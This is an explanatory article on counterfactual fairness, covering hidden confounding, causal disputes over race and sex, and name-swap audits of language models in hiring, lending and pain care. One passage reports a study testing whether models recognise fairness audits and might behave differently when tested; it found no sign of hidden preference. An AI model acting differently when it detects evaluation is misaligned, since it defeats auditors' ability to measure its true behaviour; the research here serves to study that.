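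The result for race contains little causal information, although it looks the most precise. The learned graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The spurious effect must then equal the whole observed gap, and its interval reflects only uncertainty in estimating that gap.

The same graph implies that the COMPAS score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* assumed that race has no causes and that there are no hidden common causes, and found that classifiers trained on these records were very unfair. The two studies examined different predictors, but the difference in their assumptions about race could be enough to lead to opposite conclusions.

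The COMPAS study's researchers still regard the spurious effect as unfair. They argue that when an algorithm produces the score and nobody has a full list of the variables behind the association, the gap is not excusable just because race did not cause it.

The results for age are more informative, since both causal effects have a clear sign. However, a 95% interval is narrower than the full range of possible effects. When several models fit the data equally well, the share of draws from each kind of model depends partly on the method's prior probabilities. A model whose effects fall outside the interval may fit the data just as well as one whose effects fall inside it.

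### Fairness under several causal models

A modeller who can't choose between a few causal models can require the predictor to be approximately fair in all of them. Russell and colleagues introduced their tolerance ε for this purpose. The user supplies a list of fully specified models and a value for ε, and training produces a single predictor by penalising any violation beyond ε in any of the models.

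In the earlier test-score example, the groups' average scores differ by 3 points, and two different models fit those averages. In one, A adds all 3 points. In the other, A adds 2 points, and family wealth, which has a hidden link to A, accounts for the remaining point.

| Predictor | Shift if A adds 3 points | Shift if A adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| X − 2A | 1 | 0 |
| X − 3A | 0 | 1 |
| X − 2.5A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
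| 0.5 × (X − 2.5A) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A tolerance of 0.5 allows the compromise in the third row. If the tolerance is 0.25, the predictor can respond only half as strongly to the score. With a tolerance of zero, a linear predictor would have to ignore the score, because no single correction removes both 2 and 3 points.

The method allows a hidden cause to influence A, provided the user includes it in one of the models. The guarantee covers only the listed models, although in this example it also holds for any effect of A between 2 and 3 points. If A actually added 1 point, X − 2.5A would shift by 1.5. The method is therefore better suited to disagreements about specific causal models than to a general concern that the models omit something.

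### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It dates back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer. The user sets a limit on the strength of hidden causes, calculates the worst case under that limit, and repeats this for different limits.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply this to predictors built from residuals. The user supplies a causal graph and a maximum correlation between the error terms of different features. The method then works as follows.

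1. Fit the graph without hidden causes and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit the graph again with correlated errors, as if hidden causes linked the features.
3. Use this second model to generate each person's counterfactual features.
4. Calculate residuals for those features with the first model, and measure how much the prediction changes.
5. Search for the permitted correlations that produce the largest average squared change.

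One test used the law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute and a hidden cause linking students' earlier grades to their LSAT scores. As the correlation rose from about 0.1 to 0.9, unfairness increased only gradually and stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. A survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service showed a similar pattern.

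This is less reassuring than it seems. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as their distance from the fair predictor's output, so the fair and ordinary predictors were not compared on the same measure. More importantly, their hidden causes link features to one another but never to A, so the analysis leaves out the kind of hidden cause that made X − 3A unfair. In a purely linear model, the hidden causes they include would do no harm, because A would still be independent of everything hidden. Comparing the groups would then give A's correct total effect on each feature, and the residuals would not change with A.

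Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes to link A to the covariates, the mediators or the outcome. The user limits the strength of these links by choosing a number Γ of at least 1. With two groups, no hidden trait can be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other among people with the same recorded covariates. At Γ = 1, A has no hidden link to anything else.

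For the lender without the region column, 33% of people in group 0 were approved. With Γ = 1.5, this limit puts the share of group 1 who would have been approved with the other religion between 33/1.5 = 22% and 33 × 1.5 = 49.5%. The limit also applies to the share who would have been refused, which matters when Γ is large.

| Γ | Group 1 approved if A were 0 | Total effect of A on group 1 |
|---|---|---|
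| 1 | 33% | 23 points |
| 1.5 | 22% to 49.5% | 6.5 to 34 points |
| 2 | 16.5% to 66% | −10 to 39.5 points |
| 4 | 8% to 83% | −27 to 48 points |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −44 to 56 points |

The true effect is 11 points, so the analysis that assumes no hidden causes overestimates it by more than a factor of two. The conclusion that religion raises approval holds until Γ reaches about 1.7. But being born in the north is four times as common in group 1, so an analyst who suspected such a difference could not rule out an effect of zero.

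Schröder and colleagues also use their bounds to train predictors. The user sets a tolerance for each of the three effects, and training keeps each effect's worst case within its tolerance. Because the three effects add up to the gap, setting them all to zero would also give demographic parity, which is stricter than counterfactual fairness.

In a simulation with a hidden cause of both A and the outcome, the direct effect was 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, 0.05 to 0.06 for one trained for fairness without allowing for hidden causes, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the new method. The results for the simpler fairness training varied by about 0.05 between runs, so the new method's advantage over it is uncertain. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for American drug offenders. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the new one predicted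 similar sentences for both groups, but nobody knows the true effects in those data.

### The Berkeley admissions data again

In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted about 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. The gap is 14 points in the smaller dataset that most researchers use. Department choice alone could produce such a gap, as in the earlier example with two departments, but so could a direct preference for men.

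The original investigators compared men and women within departments, found little difference, and concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated. The statistician William Kruskal objected that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision.

Suppose 60% of the women who apply to a department are well prepared, but 40% of the men are. The department admits half of the well-prepared women, three quarters of the well-prepared men, and nobody else. It then admits 30% of each sex, even though a well-prepared woman is less likely to be admitted than a well-prepared man.

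*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for hidden causes of this kind and tests three versions of the claim that sex had no direct effect on admission:

- The causal graph has no arrow from sex to the decision.
- For every department, setting applicants' sex would not change the admission rate if everyone applied there.
- For every department, changing an applicant's sex would not change that applicant's decision.

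The paper assumes that sex has no causes in the graph, that it shares no hidden cause with department choice or admission, and that there is no selection. Under these assumptions, all three claims place the same restriction on the data.

If sex has no direct effect, a given department would either admit an applicant whatever their sex or refuse them whatever their sex. The men it admitted are all of the first kind, and the women it refused are all of the second. Since sex is independent of everything hidden, each kind is equally common among men and women. So the share of all men whom the department admitted, plus the share of all women whom it refused, cannot exceed 100%. The same is true with the sexes swapped.

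The Berkeley data satisfy these inequalities. The researchers drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the records and found no violations. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable", because the data fit some models with discrimination and some without.

The test had almost no chance of finding discrimination in this dataset. No department received more than about a third of either sex's applications, so the shares could not add up to nearly 100%, however biased the committees were. The paper's bounds on the direct effect in a department are equally weak. Their width is 200 percentage points minus the percentage of men and the percentage of women who applied there, so it is at least 130 points for every department.

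The earlier conclusion that Berkeley's admissions were not counterfactually fair still holds when hidden causes link department choice and admission. The paper proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity even then, as long as no hidden cause links sex to department choice or admission.

### When the bounds can settle a case

Stronger evidence has to come from outside the records. A limit such as Γ = 1.5 is persuasive if the auditor can compare it with something known. If every recorded trait that matters to the lender is at most 1.2 times as common in one group as in the other, a hidden trait with a ratio as high as 1.7 seems unlikely, though possible. If some recorded traits are three times as common in one group, the auditor has little reason to trust the same finding.

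Access to the predictor helps more. An auditor who can run the lender's model and has all its inputs can rerun it for each member of group 1 with only A changed. The average change in output is the direct effect on that group. Hidden causes cannot distort this calculation, because they can affect the model's output only through inputs the auditor already has.

In the lending example, this would establish that 5 of the 23 points are direct. The other 18 would still be an unknown mixture of indirect and spurious effects, and counterfactual fairness depends on that mixture. But the auditor would already know that the lender treats people with identical records differently because of their religion. Nobody could establish similar direct discrimination by the Berkeley committees from their admission records.

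## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes at all

An auditor can easily rerun a lender's model with a different entry for race. Counterfactual fairness instead requires an intervention on the applicant's race itself and its effects on schooling, income and test scores. Some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers doubt that such an intervention has a definite meaning. If it doesn't, the question of whether race has causal ancestors has no answer.

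### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that there is "no causation without manipulation". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that Holland and Rubin meant manipulations an experimenter could specify and carry out. A researcher can give a patient a drug or withhold it, so the drug has a defined effect on that patient, but nobody can give a job applicant a different race. By the standard Holland set out in 1986, the applicant's score under another race is therefore undefined, which leaves one side of the equation that defines counterfactual fairness undefined too.

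Clark and Madelyn Glymour took the opposite view in a 2014 commentary titled "Race and Sex Are Causes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann list them with Judea Pearl among those who think something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. Pearl's example, which *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) repeats, is that the moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can move the moon.

The comparison with the moon shows that a causal claim can make sense even if nobody can test it by experiment. But physicists have tested the law of gravity on many other bodies, and nobody has an equally reliable law for how race affects grades. So the manipulability objection is better understood as a warning that the effects of race are hard to establish than as a proof that asking about them is meaningless.

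Kusner and colleagues add that an intervention on race at a particular time is shorthand for several narrower interventions. Each might be feasible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications to change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues also argue that we can call unfairness real only because there are plausible causal chains from race to outcomes.

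This shorthand is only as clear as the list of changes it stands for. The applicant in group 1 scored 5 on a test, including two points gained from better schools. If the list contains only a change of name, the score stays at 5, but if it also contains a change of schools, the score falls to 3.

### When an "effect" is part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a stronger objection, which would apply even if researchers could manipulate anything. It concerns modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, so that intervening on one leaves the others unchanged. Pearl's procedure relies on this assumption when it replaces the equation for A and keeps the rest.

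Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is Catholicism. A modeller might draw an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass, or from attending Mass to being Catholic. They think both are mistakes because practices like this are part of what Catholicism is, a relation they call constitutive. Causes come before their effects, but constitutive relations hold at a single moment. For example, August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, and a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water. If Catholicism were modular, all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple without changing Catholicism's meaning or any of its other effects.

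Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works the same way. In the Berkeley admissions example, modellers draw an arrow from sex to choice of department, but the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Removing that association would change the meaning of sex, so a modeller could not assume that admissions committees would still respond to sex as they do now.

Their reason for including such associations in the category is moral. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that makes sex discrimination a public concern, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the officer's rejections would start to be that kind of wrong. A model that treats sex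 as only a bodily trait therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race in 2019. She wrote, in a passage quoted in *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026), that the causal model of discrimination rests on "a flawed theory of what the category of race references". She concluded that racial discrimination cannot be defined as the effect of race.

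Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider three theories of race. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary such a category separately from that context. The third theory, that race is a biological trait, would suit an intervention on race, but they reject it as scientifically outdated.

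Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism is partly mistaken. They describe counterfactual fairness as holding a person's other features fixed, but the definition allows everything that A influences to change. Their question about how a modeller can know which features depend on race is still unanswered.

A defender of counterfactual fairness can reply that it concerns one applicant in a society that otherwise stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can stop attending Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Likewise, changing one applicant's sex would not change what sex means. This seems a good answer to the worry about shifting meanings, but it does not settle which of the applicant's features are part of her sex and which are effects of it.

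### What becomes of ancestors and descendants

That boundary determines which variables a predictor may use. Let A be whether someone is Catholic and M be whether they attend Mass. Suppose these are the only variables, and a lender wants to use M.

| Relation | Does the non-descendant lemma permit M? | Does A have an ancestor? |
|---|---|---|
| A → M | No | No |
| M → A | Yes | Yes |
| M is part of A | No answer | No answer |

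In the bottom row, M changes whenever A does, but as part of the same change, so M is not a descendant of A. The no-ancestor assumption is neither true nor false until someone decides whether "A" means Catholic identity alone or the whole bundle of practices.

Kusner and colleagues gave a mother's race as an example of an ancestor of her child's race in a causal graph. But Leavitt observes that nearly all theories of race and ethnicity base membership on descent. If having Black parents is part of what makes someone Black, the arrow from the mother's race to the child's race at least partly represents a definition. It would then be wrong to treat race as a root node, but also misleading to treat the mother's race as an ordinary cause.

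Silva dismisses a related argument as an old "zombie". He summarises it as the claim that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and it is not obvious that one intervention could control all of them. He is right that this does not follow, since an employer's reaction to a name can cause a rejection even if nobody can define an intervention on race as a whole. But his reply, in a footnote, addresses the complexity of race and not where race ends and its effects begin. Silva's wider view that choosing the sensitive attributes is a value judgement suggests a better answer, which is that the modeller could decide openly which features to count as part of race.

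*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal way to treat race as a cause. It compares race to a colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can explain a peck by saying that the object was crimson or, more abstractly, that it was red. Redness can still be a cause even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. The two descriptions belong to separate models, with a rule that translates one into the other.

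For race, the rule would state which combinations of lower-level features, such as ancestry, name or education, count as each race. An intervention on race is then any change to those features that changes a person's race under the rule. Features outside the rule can again be ancestors or descendants of race.

Many different lower-level changes can count as the same change of race. A full abstraction requires them all to have the same effect, though Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate agreement. If changing schools lowers a test score by two points and changing a name doesn't change it, race has no single effect on the score. The modeller must then choose a comparison and justify it.

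### Choosing when to intervene

The choice becomes easier once the modeller specifies when the intervention happens. Suppose the two-point advantage of group 1 comes equally from primary and secondary school. The table shows how changing A from 1 to 0 at different times affects the applicant who scored 5.

| Time of intervention | New score | Fair predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 3 | X − 2A |
| Start of secondary school | 4 | X − A |
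| Moment of decision | 5 | X |

Intervening on race or sex later in a person's life leaves fewer variables as descendants of the attribute, because more of that life has already happened, but there has also been more time for other variables to influence the attribute and so become its ancestors.

The usual proposal for the latest possible time comes from James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who in 2011 shifted attention from a person's race to how a decision-maker perceives it. An experimenter can change this perception, for instance by changing the name on a file, and researchers now test language models the same way. The effect is on the decision-maker, who might respond differently to two people of different races.

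Perceived race violates the no-ancestor assumption, because a person's name, appearance and address all influence it. An applicant's grades and income already exist when the decision-maker forms the perception, so they are not its descendants, and the lemma allows a counterfactually fair model to use them. A scoring model that receives neither race nor any cue that counts as part of it is automatically counterfactually fair. Replacing race with perceived race therefore turns counterfactual fairness into fairness through unawareness, which it was meant to improve on. The resulting criterion clearly concerns how the decision-maker treats applicants, but it no longer corrects for earlier disadvantage.

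Perception is also more complicated than it sounds. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on what they perceive as race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* describes the related criticism that perception misses much of what race involves. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", so that researchers can study one component at a time.

Leavitt argues that researchers do not have to hold everything else equal. In his example, a prosecutor reads an arrest file that gives the arrestee's race, neighbourhood and prior record. Researchers could compare a Black and a white arrestee from the same poor, largely Black neighbourhood, or arrestees from neighbourhoods typical of each group. Both comparisons are possible because descent, which determines racial membership, does not depend on where someone lives.

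How a study defines the effect of ethnicity can change its finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He detected no preference for Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits were equal, but did detect one when those traits varied with ethnicity.

The lender example shows how this relates to counterfactual fairness. The lender's approval rates differed by 23 points between two religious groups. Religion influenced education, and region of birth was associated with religion.

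| What changes with religion | Difference in approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5 points |
| Education, which religion influences | 11 points |
| Every trait, to match the other group | 23 points |

Counterfactual fairness concerns the middle row. The bottom row is Leavitt's comparison with typical members of each group, and it equals the gap that must be zero under demographic parity. Someone who regards education and region as part of a religious identity therefore has a reason to prefer parity, which requires no causal graph.

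*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) calls its approach "fairness given the difference", a phrase it credits to Kohler-Hausmann. The method compares a complainant with a counterfactual version of that person whose other attributes have changed along with the protected one, which avoids the artificial comparison in which only race differs. But it still draws a causal arrow from the protected attribute to the others, so the constitutive objection still applies.

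### Looking backwards instead of intervening

Backtracking counterfactuals change the background variables and leave every equation as it is, so they involve no interventions. The changed variables describe earlier circumstances that would have produced a different present.

Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, illustrate the difference between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals with a factory where a single signal has stopped two production lines. They consider whether line B would have kept running if line A had. An intervention on line A leaves the signal on, so line B would still have stopped. In a backtracking counterfactual, line A would have kept running because there was no signal, so line B would have kept running too.

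von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, turned this idea into a general procedure.

1. Choose a rule for how likely each alternative set of background values is, given the actual ones. It will usually favour small changes.
2. Infer the actual background values from the person's record, and keep only the alternatives that give the attribute its new value.
3. Run the unchanged equations on those alternatives.

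If the attribute has an ancestor, the result can differ from that of an intervention. For example, the lender approves everyone with parental origin P = 1, and 90% of people have the religion usual for their origin. One approved applicant has P = 1 and the usual religion, A = 1. If this applicant had instead had A = 0, either their parental origin would have been different or they would not have had the religion usual for it.

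Suppose each of these two background facts keeps its actual value with probability s and is otherwise drawn afresh from the population. The probability that the applicant's parental origin would have been different is then

(0.45 + 0.05s) / (0.5 + 0.1s)

This falls from 90% when s = 0 to about 83% as s approaches 1. The applicant would therefore probably have been refused if they had had the other religion, but an intervention on religion would never reverse the decision. Backtracking detects this loophole in counterfactual fairness without treating every ancestor as sensitive.

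Backtracking on a sensitive attribute A gives a different answer from intervening on it only if A has an ancestor, which may be a hidden common cause. If A has none, only its own background variable can explain a different value of A, and changing that variable affects only A and its descendants, as an intervention would. In a numerical example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, changing a variable's own background input gave an outcome of 3, the same as intervening, whereas changing its parent gave 4. So if sex at birth has no ancestors, backtracking on it would give the same answer as intervening.

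Backtracking also avoids some disputes about which variables cause which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that its answers depend only on how the measured variables respond to the background ones. If two variables always match, the answers are the same whether one causes the other or both share a cause. A modeller could therefore leave open whether attending Mass makes people Catholic or the reverse. However, backtracking cannot show which variable caused the harm, and its answers depend on the rule chosen in step 1.

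Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking differently. They hold the sensitive attribute fixed, change the decision, and examine what else about the person would have had to differ. Their method does not require that the attribute have ancestors or that an intervention on race make sense.

In Bynum and colleagues' hiring example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has above-average qualifications. Suppose qualifications have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Minority applicants get offers only if their qualifications are above 0, so the qualifications of those with offers average 0.8. Majority applicants all get offers, so theirs average 0. The employer therefore fails Bynum and colleagues' main criterion, which requires the qualifications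 that would go with an offer to have the same distribution for each applicant as for the whole population.

The criterion measures inequality in society as well as in the predictor. On the law school data, Bynum and colleagues tested four predictors, including a random one and one built to be counterfactually fair. When they counted the entrance exam score as part of a student's opportunities, all four failed the criterion, because the scores differed between racial groups and no predictor could change that. A law school could use this result as evidence that applicants had unequal chances before they applied, but could not use it to choose between the four predictors.

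### The but-for test in American law

The US Supreme Court set out a counterfactual test in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), a case about Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The test, which Mossé and colleagues quote, is to vary "one thing at a time" and check whether the result would have been different. A thing that makes such a difference is a "but-for" cause.

The Court held that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men discriminates because of sex, since the employer would have kept a woman who was attracted to men. This comparison holds attraction to men fixed. If it instead held attraction to one's own sex fixed, it would compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer might also have fired. The result of a test that changes "one thing" therefore depends on how one describes the person.

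Counterfactual fairness changes only the sensitive attribute A and lets the effects follow, so the two tests can disagree, as they did over the raw and corrected test scores. But both have the same loophole for ancestors of A. If A is religion, a decision based on parental origin passes both tests.

The tests also differ in scope, because a but-for claim concerns one decision about one person, while the formal definition covers every possible record. Suppose an employer deducts a point from every woman's score, and a woman falls ten points short of the cutoff. Her sex was not a but-for cause of her rejection, but the rule is not counterfactually fair, because the deduction would decide the outcome for a woman who fell one point short. The rejected woman may still have a legal claim. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII also forbids employment practices in which sex was a "motivating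 factor", even if other factors contributed.

### What each position means for a modeller

Each position leads to different advice for a lender who wants to use counterfactual fairness for race.

| Position | Advice |
|---|---|
| Only manipulable things are causes | Test cues such as names, and make no claim about race as a whole |
| Race is shorthand for narrower interventions (Kusner and colleagues) | List the interventions and when they happen |
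| Social features are part of race (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann) | Model what makes up the category before asking what is fair |
| Race is an abstraction (Mossé and colleagues) | State which features make up race, and check whether different changes to them have different effects |
| Several effects of race are legitimate (Leavitt) | Choose one and defend it, or report several |

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's advice is the hardest to apply, because they propose diagrams of what makes up a category but give no method for building a predictor from one. Kasirzadeh and Smart offer a checklist whose items include which theory of race the modeller has adopted, whom the modeller consulted about it, and whether that theory could itself cause harm.

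The dispute matters less for a lender who leaves out every feature that might be an effect of race or part of race than for one who keeps such features and subtracts the influence of race, as X − 2A does. Subtracting an effect makes sense if race and the test score are separate things. But if doing well or badly on the test is partly what belonging to the group means, it is unclear what the remaining number measures.

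## Swapping names and pronouns to test language models

People can test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by changing only a person's name, pronouns or stated identity in a text, such as a job application, and comparing the model's outputs. They can do this whether or not race as a whole can be a cause, because they only have to change the text.

The method comes from studies of human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Researchers later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of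 1.6 points.

The tester chooses the name, so nothing else in the experiment influences it. The no-ancestor assumption therefore holds by design, and ignorability follows, as it does when researchers assign a drug at random. Language models are also easier to test than human employers because a tester can give the same model both versions of a file and doesn't have to infer one of the results from a causal model.

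### What a swap leaves out

Swapping names and pronouns leaves the rest of the text fixed, so the test ignores any influence of race or sex on schooling, work history or grades. A model that ranks people by the raw score in the earlier test-score example would pass. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their own medical tests. Swapping a description of the patient tests whether a model responds to those words, but does not test the causal counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues defined.

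Besides race, a name can suggest someone's class, age or country of origin, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely points to a single attribute. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage applications, non-English names led models to label bank deposits as possibly foreign in 74% of cases. If a name swap changes a lending decision, the cause could be the race or the foreignness that the name suggests.

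Different cues for the same group can give opposite results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit statements of race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

### From toxic comments to decisions about people

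Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the swap test to software that detects abusive comments. One classifier rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. They proposed a standard called counterfactual token fairness. Given a list of identity terms, a classifier f meets it if

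|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

whenever x′ is the comment x with one identity term swapped for another.

Sometimes a model should score the original and swapped sentences differently. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and in principle exclude them from the requirement that scores match, though they had no reliable way to detect them. They expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments, so they mainly measured fairness on those comments.

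To make a classifier meet the standard, the researchers added a training penalty proportional to the difference between its raw scores for a comment and for the swapped version. With the strongest penalty, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, and a measure of overall accuracy barely changed. For identity terms not included in the training, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

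The penalty also made the classifier worse at catching toxic comments that contained identity terms. It missed 83 that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. The identity term contributed to the toxicity in 27 of the 83. Limiting the penalty to harmless comments did not solve the problem, because the classifier still learned to treat identity terms as nearly interchangeable.

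In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the test to decisions about people. They had a language model draft 96 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. They reviewed the drafts by hand and kept 70 in which "yes" clearly favoured the person. Combining these with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts.

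Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when only a name indicated race, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. Telling the model that the law forbade it to consider protected characteristics, and asking it to imagine a profile without them, removed most of the differences, while its decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

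### Random flips and real sensitivity

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt does not. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical model ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, a rate they call the instability floor. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

Suppose a model says yes with probability p for the original text and p′ for the swapped one. The chance that two independent runs, one on each text, give different answers is

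p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′) + (p′ − p)²

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two texts' floors. Only the last term comes from the swap, and squaring makes it small. If a swap raises the chance of approval from 50% to 60%, the average floor is 49% and the flip rate is 50%. This large bias adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness.

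The direction of the flips is more informative. In 1,000 such cases, about 300 refusals would become approvals and 200 approvals would become refusals. If the swap had no effect, the two kinds of flip would be about equally common. McNemar's test compares these counts and can reveal a consistent bias from a single run of each version, but opposite effects on different people can cancel out. Finding such effects requires running each case repeatedly.

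These quantities correspond to the two versions of prediction stability. For a swapped text, counterfactual fairness requires p = p′, whereas the strict version requires that the answer never flip. A model with p = p′ = 0.5 is like the one that tossed separate coins for an applicant and her counterfactual self.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same, and repeating the same prompt doesn't measure this effect. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they instead rephrased one sentence without changing its meaning. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study using rephrasing as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rephrasing did. The same method still detected a consistent gender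 bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

The comparison suggests that DeepSeek-R1 is not especially sensitive to sex. But such a model can still fail the strict version of the test if changing one word about a patient's sex changes the diagnosis, and that change matters to the patient even if a different phrasing might also have caused it.

### Two audits of hiring decisions

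Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and an invented candidate, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. The researchers set the models to minimise randomness.

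The table shows some of the results, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that White names received more callbacks.

| Model | White minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. No later model significantly favoured White names, and nine of the 13 significantly favoured Black ones. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

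Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed because developers changed how they train models to behave, but they did not test this. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit, so there is little evidence about how typical it was of its generation.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less bias in five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and the urgency of medical cases, using 12 basic profiles in each area and 40 names. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time.

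None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The average callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. The two audits do not necessarily conflict. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in Gao and colleagues' test. A gap of that size in one model might not show up in an average over five.

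Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models can detect that they are being tested. The models always gave equal ranks to four applications that differed only in the name. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This does not show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby.

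The researchers then disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications, balanced so that no group had better ones overall. The models described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still detected no racial difference. For hiring, the data ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking. The results for lending and medicine were less precise. Being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, so if an audit always lists one group first, the effect of order could be mistaken for racial bias.

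### Pain treatment

Black and other minority patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and models that learn from medical texts could reproduce this disparity. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for such a bias in 17 models, running some with several settings. The models read cases about patients of four races and two sexes, with identity either stated or suggested by a name. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

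The study collected 58,080 responses and made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same symptoms. No difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out average differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was weaker, because differences of up to about 16 percentage points remained possible for some models and groups.

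Six comparisons passed a less strict correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men. But overall, changing a patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than running the same prompt again. The choice of model mattered far more, with the White male patient receiving the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

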